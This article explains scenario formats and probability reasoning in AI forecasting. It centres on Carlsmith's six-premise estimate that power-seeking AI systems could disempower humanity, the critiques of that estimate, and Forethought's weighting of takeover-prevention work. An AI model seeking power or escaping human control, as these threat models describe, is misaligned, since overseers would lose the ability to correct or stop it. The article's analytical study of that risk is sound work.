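# Mainline scenarios and scenario trees in AI forecasting

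## One story, a tree or a set of futures

In forecasting, a scenario is an account of how events might unfold, including who does what, in what order and with what result. People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) write scenarios because the events they study depend on one another. Whether companies keep control of the systems they build may depend on whether governments have agreed to slow development, and separate forecasts of the two events would hide that connection. Scenarios come in several formats, and the format matters because a vivid account of the year 2035 may be a prediction, a test for somebody's plan or a proposal. Readers often cannot tell which from the prose alone.

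### Four formats

A mainline scenario is a single detailed story that its author regards as the most plausible course of events, or close to it. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is an early example from AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes it as one detailed timeline, written in 2021, that covers growth in computing power, technical advances and the incentives of institutions. AI 2027, from the AI Futures Project, is a later and better-known example. Writing such a story forces the author to be specific about causes and dates, but the story does not by itself show how much probability the author gives to the outcomes it leaves out.

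A scenario tree is a diagram of possible futures in which each node is an event or a choice. A node where the future can go two or more ways is a branch point. Each branch leaving it has a conditional probability, which is the probability of that branch given the events that led to it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the node at its end, called the reach probability. Trees suit a planner who wants to know how likely each ending is and which earlier events it depends on. A favourable branch is a path that ends well, usually because several earlier events went right. A failure branch ends in catastrophe or another outcome the planner wants to avoid.

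A scenario set puts several contrasting futures side by side, usually without probabilities, and the futures need not be mutually exclusive. Planners use it to test whether a strategy would still work if the world turned out quite differently. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes the usual method, in which planners choose a few features of the world that would change what one ought to do, give each feature some possible values, and treat each combination as a scenario. One of the group's examples combines three timelines for artificial general intelligence (about five years, about twenty, or business as usual) with three levels of difficulty for alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend), which gives nine scenarios. The number of scenarios grows quickly as planners add features. In a project by Kilian and colleagues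 that Convergence Analysis reviews, 14 features gave 15,116,544 combinations.

People who write scenario sets therefore have to choose which futures to include, and likelihood is only one of their criteria. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, started from nine yes-or-no features, which allow 512 combinations, discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, though it did not consider the omitted ones unlikely. So if seven out of ten futures in a set end badly, a reader cannot conclude that the chance of a bad ending is 70%. This is also true of the scenario sets that governments publish.

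Planning without probabilities also has limits. Convergence Analysis, which recommends scenario sets as a complement to forecasting, concedes that a given strategy is more likely to work in some scenarios than in all of them. The planner then has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely, which requires forecasting.

A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors think should happen, as opposed to what they predict, and what people would have to do to bring it about. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) presents the standard picture of this difference in futures studies, a cone that opens out from the present and contains possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. It also describes back-casting, in which participants consider what needs doing now to achieve a future they want. AI 2040 is a prescriptive scenario that describes a favourable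 future at length. An author can propose such a future while thinking it improbable, so a low probability is no objection to the proposal itself, though it is a serious objection to a plan that works only if that future comes about.

### An example tree

A small tree makes the vocabulary concrete. All its numbers are invented and none is an estimate of anything. Suppose that governments have a 20% chance of reaching an international agreement on the development of advanced AI. If they reach one, it holds with probability 60% and collapses with probability 40%. Alignment succeeds with probability 80% if the agreement holds. If the agreement collapses, or if governments never made one, alignment succeeds with probability 30%. The tree has six endings, or leaves:

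| Path | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement holds, alignment succeeds | 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.80 | 9.6% | Good |
| Agreement holds, alignment fails | 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.20 | 2.4% | Bad |
| Agreement collapses, alignment succeeds | 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.30 | 2.4% | Good |
| Agreement collapses, alignment fails | 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 | 5.6% | Bad |
| No agreement, alignment succeeds | 0.80 × 0.30 | 24% | Good |
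| No agreement, alignment fails | 0.80 × 0.70 | 56% | Bad |

The six probabilities add up to 100%, and the good outcomes among them to 36%.

An author who believed these numbers and wanted to write a mainline scenario would write about the last row, where governments fail to agree and alignment fails. That would be a fair choice, since no other leaf comes near 56%. But the story would leave out the other 44% of the probability, most of which is good outcomes.

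The favourable branch that people tend to picture is the first row, in which governments agree, the agreement holds and the technical work succeeds. It has a probability of 9.6%. The technical work is much more likely to succeed when an agreement holds (80%) than otherwise (30%), but there is only a 12% chance that governments reach an agreement and it holds. There is an 80% chance that they never reach one, and those worlds account for 24 of the 36 percentage points of good outcomes, or two thirds. Someone who thought of "the good future" as a single path through an agreement would therefore overlook most of the ways in which this invented world turns out well.

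### Chance nodes and decision nodes

Every node in the example is a chance node, meaning that the person drawing the tree treats the outcome as outside their control and gives each branch a probability. At a decision node, the planner chooses the branch. Analysts usually draw chance nodes as circles and decision nodes as squares. They put no probabilities on decision branches because the tree is meant to help the planner choose among them.

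Whether a node represents chance or a choice depends on who is planning. Convergence Analysis makes this point about features of the world in general, noting that one actor may be able to change what another must take as fixed. For a university laboratory, whether governments sign an agreement is a matter of chance. A government powerful enough to settle the question alone would drop the 20% probability and compare the two branches of the tree. Alignment succeeds 60% of the time with an agreement (0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30) and 30% of the time without one. This comparison leaves out the agreement's drawbacks. It also assumes that an agreement pushed through by one government would hold as often as one that many governments wanted, which is doubtful.

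The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975) describes event trees as a modified form of the decision trees then common in business. It prefers the name "event tree" because a reactor's safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions. That reason doesn't apply to AI scenarios, in which laboratories, legislatures and armies make choices at nearly every node. An author who draws all of those nodes as circles, the symbol for chance events, has taken an outsider's point of view, perhaps without meaning to.

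### Where the formats came from

The practice of writing scenarios for planners came out of American defence research. SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that it is widely credited to Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did much of its work for the US military. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, Kahn had left by 1962 to co-found another think tank, the Hudson Institute. His own account of the method, the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, dates from some years after he left RAND. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, cites it as part of *The Year 2000*, a book Kahn published with Anthony Wiener in 1967.

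Kahn defined scenarios as attempts to describe a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He wrote that they might give an analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices", and that the analyst could then explore the branches more or less systematically. This is close to a scenario tree without the numbers, and far from a mainline scenario. Kahn denied that scenarios were predictive devices. He considered plausibility a great virtue, but warned planners not to limit themselves to the most plausible or probable course, because history would probably keep producing sequences that most observers would have dismissed. When critics found his crises paranoid, he replied that a planner's responsibilities require him to care most about the many ways things can go wrong, though he should also take an interest in what can go right.

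Companies took up the method in the late 1960s. Fosbrook ties the change to a loss of confidence in forecasts that extrapolated recent economic trends, and calls scenario planning a "non-calculative" technique. This origin helps explain why scenario sets still tend to come without probabilities. The most famous corporate case is the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell, where Pierre Wack, who knew Kahn's work, led the planners for much of the 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalls a first trial at Shell's French company that combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, into four scenarios. He thought the result nearly useless, because combining obvious uncertainties produced obvious strategies that contradicted one another.

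The scenarios that Wack's team showed to top management in September 1972 were more pointed. One family of three assumed a disruption of oil supply around 1975 and varied the response to it. A second family assumed that there would somehow be enough energy, as most Shell managers expected, to show them what would have to go right. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, is an early example of breaking a favourable branch into the conditions it depends on. First, oil companies would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each province and at very little for all of them together. Second, the producing countries would have to pump out their oil to suit their customers. Third, because there would be no spare capacity anywhere, there could be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

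Wack reckoned that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what the planners had told them. In 1973 the planners changed course. They dropped the scenarios of ample energy and told managers that the disruption was coming whatever particular events occurred. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which it was delayed by five and fifteen years, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Wack's set now had something very like a mainline scenario at its centre, although Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". The oil embargo followed that October. Wack ran the exercise himself and wrote his article twelve years after its success, so his account deserves the same caution as any such memoir.

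The use of probabilities came from engineering. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how Bell Labs adapted decision trees in 1962 to trace failures in the US ballistic missile programme. The resulting fault trees work back from a failure to the components that could cause it, while event trees work forwards from a first mishap to its possible consequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, combined the two. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study. His team had to estimate the risk of a major release of radioactivity because US commercial plants had not yet had any to count.

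The study's illustrative tree starts with a broken cooling pipe and branches on five yes-or-no questions, including whether the reactor shuts down, whether emergency cooling works and, last, whether the containment building stays intact, which gives 32 paths. The analysts then dropped the shutdown question and split emergency cooling into an early and a late phase, which again gave 32 paths, and pruned the tree to 12. If early cooling fails, for instance, the core melts whether or not late cooling works. The example tree above has six leaves instead of eight for the same reason, since whether an agreement holds matters only if governments make one. Users of trees still need the Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysts' warning that drawing events as separate branches does not make them independent. A loss of electric power, for example, would disable several safety systems together.

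To put probabilities on the branches, the team relied mainly on fault trees and records of component failures. Even so, experts had trouble agreeing on such numbers. Wellock reports that in an earlier dispute General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. WASH-1400 itself was fiercely criticized for incomplete data and flawed calculations, and the commission partly rejected it in 1979. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the outside committee that reviewed WASH-1400 praised its methodology, and Wellock credits WASH-1400 with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The structure of the tree proved sounder than the numbers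 on it. A forecaster who draws a tree for AI has no failure records for treaties on advanced AI and has to supply most of the numbers by judgement.

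## What probability theory says about paths and branches

The multiplication that led from the branches of the example tree to its leaves is an application of the product rule. For a story with four events the rule reads

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where the vertical bar means "given". No factor can be greater than 1, so each detail that an author adds either lowers the probability of the story or, at best, leaves it alone. Detail tends to have the opposite effect on readers, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

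Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario has ten steps and that each step has an 80% chance of going as written, whatever happened before. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8^10, or 10.7%. It is still the best single guess, because a story that departs from it at one particular step has a probability of only 2.7%, and stories with more departures are even less likely. But there are ten ways to get one step wrong and 45 ways to get two wrong, so the most likely number of wrong steps is two (30%), ahead of one (27%) and none (11%). The author can therefore expect to get about eight of the ten steps right.

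### Likeliest, median and sampled paths

An author who wants a best-guess story might go through it month by month and write down the most likely option each time. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, described the problem with this method in August 2026 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely option in any given month is that it doesn't happen, so the story never includes it. Yet the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. With ten independent kinds of event, each with a 3% chance per month, the method still produces a story with none, although two years would contain about seven on average and the chance of none is below 0.1%.

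The result also depends on how finely the author divides up time. Over a two-year block, the most likely outcome is that at least one extraordinary event happens. Two authors with identical beliefs could therefore write opposite stories if one planned by the month and the other in two-year blocks. Lifland makes the same point when he says it depends on the level of abstraction.

Choosing the most likely branch at every node may not lead to the most likely leaf. For example, suppose a first node splits 60 to 40, the 60% branch divides equally among three continuations, and the 40% branch has one continuation with a probability of 90%. Following the 60% branch leads to a leaf with a probability of 20%, but the most likely leaf, at 36%, is on the 40% branch.

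A median is the value that the outcome is as likely to fall below as above, so it exists only for outcomes that can be put in order, such as dates. A complete path has no median, because events such as a coup, a treaty and the theft of an AI model can't be ranked. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030. A story that puts the milestone in 2027 uses the most likely year and still has an 82% chance of being too early. AI 2027 had a version of this problem. According to Lifland, its timeline was close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

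The remaining way to pick a story is to sample it, choosing a branch at random at each node in proportion to the probabilities. About half of the two-year stories sampled from the 3% model would contain an extraordinary event, which is the correct share. Lifland thinks that AI 2027 probably did too little of this and that the team maybe should have sampled more "crazy things". The drawback he sees is that critics can then call any such event very unlikely, and they will usually be right about that event. A single sample also doesn't show how the probability is spread, which takes many samples or the tree itself.

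### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known application of the product rule to AI follows a failure branch. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates how likely AI systems are to take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

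| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with a high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
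| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to about 5% and calls his numbers subjective and unstable. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note doesn't include new figures for the separate premises.

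Carlsmith also describes three ways such a calculation can mislead. A forecaster may fail to properly imagine a world where the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. The final probability may depend on the number of premises, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this last reason, Carlsmith accepts that his 5% is a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two to cover power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

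### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, named this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Most people feel uneasy assigning a 98% probability to anything uncertain. A writer can therefore make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability.

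Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, makes this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He calculates that a forecaster who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-stage format.

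Carlsmith had tried to guard against this. An appendix to his report restates the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrives at about 5%. If the number of stages had determined the answer, the shorter version should have produced a higher figure. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he was trying to keep his figures consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

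Most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith seems to be about AI itself, including how hard alignment is and whether governments would respond to a disaster that fell short of catastrophe. Soares says so himself before he turns to Carlsmith's style of argument, and his own figures support it. He gives the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. With off-the-cuff numbers for the six premises, he gets 69%, and he takes the drop as a sign that even he had not fully allowed for the fallacy. The drop is eight percentage points, whereas he and Carlsmith are 72 points apart.

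His advice on the later stages is useful even to readers who reject his totals. If events have already followed the first two stages of a list, its author was probably right about something, and the later stages deserve much higher probabilities than they did before any of the stages had happened. Carlsmith agrees, and says in his replies that he has been thinking about revising his fifth premise, because AI doing a trillion dollars of damage may be more closely tied to AI disempowering everyone than he had allowed.

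### Which side gets the "ands"

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion requires all of several conditions, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe is conjunctive, so humanity avoids this particular catastrophe if any of the six premises fails. Soares thinks this structure is backwards, because survival requires many things to go right and there are many routes to ruin. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and the research community is competent and serious about it. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he does not endorse, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

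Carlsmith's appendix also contains "positive" versions of his argument, which list the ways humanity might be fine and put the probability of that at about 95%. Soares replies that these don't help, since they restate the same tree in terms of survival. A disjunctive argument can also bias the estimate upward. If a forecaster gives each of six sufficient conditions an even chance in turn, the total comes to 63 in 64. Soares would rather see Carlsmith compare a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival, and explain why they disagree.

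Others have made similar arguments. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the idea to a single node, whether AI that can do science and engineering would quickly outperform humans. It argues that AI has several possible advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that many of them would be enough on their own. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects to Carlsmith's framing, which asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe. Lifland suspects that this question biases people towards low estimates, and would rather ask whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. His question describes a favourable branch with a demanding end point.

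Carlsmith gives two main replies. First, the survival argument assumes that humanity needs all three conditions, which he says is not certain. People might survive with less than 20 years' notice, and a research community of middling ability might solve an easy version of the problem. Second, he doubts that his premises overlook much. Nearly any story in which AI takes power includes enormous damage and the loss of human control, so the routes he left out are unlikely to account for more than half of the risk.

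His more general answer is that arguments differ in how many conditions they contain, and a forecaster has to judge this case by case. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is conjunctive, and nobody should hesitate to multiply the probabilities. He adds that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide some of its conditions.

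This seems right, and it applies to favourable branches too. Before multiplying any probabilities, a scenario writer has to settle a factual question, whether a good future requires an international agreement or only becomes more likely with one. In the example tree, an agreement makes a good future more likely but isn't required.

### Shared causes

Soares's remark about later stages has a simple mathematical basis, as another invented example shows. Suppose a good outcome needs three safeguards to work. Each works 90% of the time in an easy world and 30% of the time in a hard one, and within either world they are independent. The two worlds are equally likely, so each safeguard has a 60% chance of working overall. A forecaster who multiplied the three 60% chances together would put the chance of a good outcome at 21.6%. The correct figure is 37.8%, the average of 72.9% in the easy world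 and 2.7% in the hard one.

The forecaster's error was in the conditional probabilities, not the product rule. If the first safeguard works, the probability of an easy world rises from 50% to 75%, and the second safeguard then has a 75% chance of working. If the second also works, the probability of an easy world rises to 90%, and the third safeguard has an 84% chance of working. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.75 by 0.84 gives 37.8%, the correct probability that all three work.

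The gap widens as the path gets longer. With ten safeguards, the naive product is 0.6% and the correct figure is 17.4%, nearly all of it from the easy world. A long favourable branch may therefore have a far higher probability than the naive product if one underlying cause, such as competent governments or an easy technical problem, would bring about most of its conditions.

The same dependence is bad news when the safeguards are backups for one another, so that any one of them would be enough.

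| | Easy world | Hard world | Correct probability | Treating the safeguards as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | 72.9% | 2.7% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| At least one works | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.8% | 93.6% |

Treating backups as independent gives a 6.4% chance that all of them fail, when the actual chance is 17.2%. The reactor analysts had this worry about a loss of electric power. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, raises a related problem for AI. He discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that resembles the "Swiss cheese" models of accident research, in which a disaster has to pass through holes in several protective layers. Grossi argues that for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the structural relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first appears.

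The shared causes are less clear in the case of AI. Carlsmith suggests fast progress concentrated in a few hands, or general incompetence in how societies respond to danger. He notes, however, that the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well governments behave. Such things may instead be linked through the forecaster's own knowledge. If Yudkowsky's general picture of AI is right, several premises become more likely together, and seeing one of them come true would be a reason to believe the picture. Two events can be dependent in this sense without being causally related, and the forecaster's probabilities should reflect that.

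### Putting distributions on the nodes

Carlsmith gives each node a single number, although he is unsure of all of them. Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, gives each node a range of values instead. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises with some changes. They took the invention of AI with general human-level abilities as given, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated an AI beyond human control from one that somebody had told to cause human extinction. A computer then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each node and multiplying the answers together. The method comes from work by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of alien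 civilizations.

Multiplying the survey's central answers in the ordinary way gave a risk of 18.7%. In about half of the simulated forecasts the risk was below 3%, while in roughly one in twenty it was 50% or more. The forecasts were this uneven because one low answer in a chain of multiplications keeps the product low. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% make about 1.3%, and no later answer, even 100%, can raise it. The headline figure in the contest copy of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is a best estimate of about 1.6%.

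That figure depends on the choice of average. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the appropriate root and converts the result back to a probability. A commenter on the essay who worked at the FTX Foundation asked whether it ever makes sense to average over possible worlds that way. In the example of the easy and hard worlds, this method gives about a 21% chance that all three safeguards work. Someone who took bets at those odds would lose money, because across many such pairs of worlds the safeguards would all work 37.8% of the time. For someone who doesn't know which world is real, the probability is the ordinary average, which by Froolow's own account remains around 15%.

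Another commenter defended the geometric mean as a good default for combining the forecasts of several equally well-informed people, with exceptions. But each of Froolow's simulated forecasts mixes answers from different respondents, rather than representing one person's view, so it may combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of containment. If some respondents are pessimistic about every node and others are optimistic about every node, random mixing understates how many people hold consistently high or consistently low estimates. Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the nodes are correlated. The essay also keeps the model's structure almost fixed. For example, it assumes that humanity has to contain only one dangerous AI, although containing the first might do nothing about the second.

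The finding about the shape of the distribution survives these objections. On the survey's numbers, a risk of around 15% would be an average over many worlds with slight danger and a few with very great danger, so it would be valuable to learn which kind we are in. Froolow also makes this argument, which doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

### When multiplying stages is sound

The product rule is a theorem, so a calculation that multiplies the probabilities of successive stages can go wrong only if its inputs are wrong or it leaves out paths. The easiest check is whether each stage is necessary. If the outcome can happen without a stage, the forecaster has to draw the other path and add its probability, which a full tree already includes. The product along one path is a fair estimate of that path's probability, but only a lower bound on the probability of that kind of outcome.

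Before choosing a probability for each stage, the forecaster has to imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have happened and ask what else would probably be true there. If the same consideration comes up at stage after stage, it should have its own node near the start of the tree. Carlsmith proposes this for a case that Soares had used as an example of the fallacy, in which the statistician Nate Silver broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into stages. Carlsmith says that if the real issue was whether Trump was an effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask that directly, and should also count the worlds in which Trump wins without being one. The two-world calculation above likewise has "easy or hard?" as its first node.

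A forecaster can also check the total by estimating it a second way. They can divide the same argument into three stages and then into six, or list the conditions for survival as fully as those for catastrophe. The estimates should roughly agree, and if they don't, at least one set of numbers is wrong.

These checks make a forecast consistent but provide no evidence about the nodes. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that there is little empirical evidence for estimating catastrophic risk from AI. Experts often rely on their best guesses instead, and Lohn recommends that policymakers also use tools that express uncertainty without probabilities. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for his six premises, the overall estimates ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

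## How decision theory weights a branch

A planner who knows how likely each branch is still has to decide which ones to work on. On the likeliest branch the planner's efforts may make no difference, while on an unlikely one a cheap precaution may prevent a disaster. For a small amount of extra effort, decision theory therefore multiplies three quantities:

value of effort on a branch = reach probability × change in the chance of a good outcome there × stakes

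The second quantity is how much the effort achieves if events reach the branch, which depends on how tractable the problem is. The stakes are the difference in value between a good and a bad outcome on that branch.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors call rough, applies this reasoning to AI. It compares worlds in which AI does all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" is the expected impact of a strategy in one of those worlds, leaving aside how likely that world is. For work that prevents AI from seizing power, leverage is the reduction in risk times the value of the future if humanity avoids a takeover. Forethought estimates that this future would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a very early transition makes it more likely that a handful of people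 end up with extreme power. At the top of that range, cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world has the same leverage as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

Forethought multiplies the value of work that would improve a future without a takeover by the chance of avoiding one. The weight a branch deserves can therefore depend on the planner's goal. A branch where takeover risk is nearly zero deserves little weight from someone trying to prevent a takeover, because their work can barely lower the risk, but a lot from someone trying to improve what comes afterwards.

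### What one percentage point is worth

In the example tree every good outcome counts the same, so the stakes don't affect a branch's weight. The table shows how much the overall chance of a good outcome, 36%, would rise if one probability improved by one percentage point and the others stayed the same.

| Probability improved by one point | Calculation | Points added to the 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Governments reach an agreement (20%) | 0.60 − 0.30 | 0.30 |
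| The agreement holds (60%) | 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.30) | 0.10 |
| Alignment succeeds if the agreement holds (80%) | 0.20 × 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Alignment succeeds if the agreement collapses (30%) | 0.20 × 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Alignment succeeds if there was never an agreement (30%) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first row, 0.60 is the chance that alignment succeeds after an agreement, whether or not the agreement holds. In the last three rows, the figure is the probability of reaching that node. Technical work that helped equally in all three situations would add a full point.

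The no-agreement branch is about 6.7 times as likely as a lasting agreement (0.80 ÷ 0.12), so work that is useful only under a lasting agreement has to be about 6.7 times as tractable to be worth as much. There is also less room for improvement under a lasting agreement. Making alignment certain to succeed there would raise the overall chance of a good outcome by 2.4 points, the same gain as raising the chance of success on the no-agreement branch by three points.

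Tractability is hard to estimate, so a planner may have to make a rough assumption, such as that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every branch. A project that multiplied the odds by 1.1 would raise a 30% chance to 32.0% and an 80% chance to 81.5%, because the same multiplier changes probabilities near 50% the most. The project would then be worth about nine times as much on the no-agreement branch. Unequal stakes could have the opposite effect. If a good outcome under a lasting agreement were worth one and a half times as much as any other, perhaps because more countries would share in it, the factor of 6.7 would fall to 4.4. Raising the chance of reaching an agreement by one point would then be worth 0.54 instead of 0.30.

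These values apply only to small changes. If researchers raised the chance of success to 60% wherever no agreement was in force, an extra point on the chance of an agreement would add only 0.12, because governments would have less need of one.

### Three rules for choosing a plan

Planners usually have to choose between whole plans that do well on different branches. In another invented example, Plan F prepares for the favourable branch, in which governments reach an agreement, and Plan N prepares for no agreement. Each percentage in the first two columns is the chance of a good outcome, and the expected value assumes a 20% chance of an agreement.

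| | With an agreement | Without an agreement | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan F | 90% | 20% | 34% | 20% | 15 points |
| Plan N | 60% | 35% | 40% | 35% | 30 points |

Expected value is the average of a plan's results, weighted by probability. A planner who maximizes it chooses plan N, at 40%, over plan F, at 34%. Plan F is 30 points better with an agreement and 15 points worse without one, so it has the higher expected value only if the probability of an agreement is above one third.

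Under the maximin rule, a planner chooses the plan whose worst result is best. Both plans do worst without an agreement, so the planner again chooses N, even if an agreement is 99% likely. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), which traces the use of maximin in statistics to Abraham Wald, calls the criterion "intentionally ultra-conservative".

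Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is the rule of choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given situation is how far it falls short of the best available plan for that situation. Plan F has no regret with an agreement and a regret of 15 points without one. Plan N has a regret of 30 points with an agreement and none without one, so a planner following the rule chooses F.

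The rules disagree because they use different parts of the table. As *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains, expected value averages across the possible states of the world, while the other two rules judge performance uniformly across them. Maximin leaves out the 30 points that Plan N gives up with an agreement. Minimax regret counts them but doesn't account for how unlikely an agreement is. With only two plans and two situations, it leads to the same choice as expected value would if the chances were even. A planner who trusts the 20% figure therefore has a reason to ignore minimax regret. It is a better rule for someone who has no idea whether governments will agree, since a plan with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whatever happens.

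### Choosing without probabilities

Many planners are in that position, especially those who work from a scenario set. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that they don't have to plan as if one theory were true. He criticizes the scientific habit of choosing a single hypothesis, often the simplest, from several that fit the evidence equally well, and doubts that this leads to good decisions. A planner can instead compare policies across all the hypotheses, which requires a decision rule such as maximin or minimax regret.

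If the planner instead treats every scenario in the set as equally likely, the answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Gustafsson (2022) describes this standard objection in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. With two scenarios, agreement and no agreement, the averages are 55% for Plan F and 47.5% for Plan N. Suppose the planner splits "no agreement" into three scenarios, in which talks never begin, break down or end in an empty statement, and each plan does as well in all three as it did under "no agreement". The averages become 37.5% for F and 41.25% for N, so the planner switches to N without having learned anything.

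Splitting a scenario this way does not affect maximin or minimax regret, but both rules have other faults. A planner using maximin would be indifferent between Plan N and a plan that gave 35% in both situations, although N is better with an agreement and no worse without one. Under minimax regret, adding a plan that the planner will not choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a third plan gives 5% with an agreement and 55% without. Plan F's largest regret rises to 35 points, while Plan N's stays at 30 and the new plan's is 85, so the planner switches from F to N.

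Mathematicians have compared the formal properties of such rules since at least Milnor's 1951 RAND memorandum, *Games Against Nature*. Gustafsson proves that a rule that ignores the splitting of scenarios must violate at least one of four other attractive principles. These include the principles that adding an option should not change the order of the existing ones, and that a plan should rank above another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. He concludes that every plausible rule is sensitive to how people divide up the possibilities.

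Maximin's ranking also depends on where in the tree the planner applies it. The table above treats the success of alignment as a chance within each situation. If the planner applied maximin to the final outcomes instead, every plan would have catastrophe as its worst result, and all the plans would rank equally. A planner who fears catastrophe therefore needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is under each plan.

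### Deciding before the branch resolves

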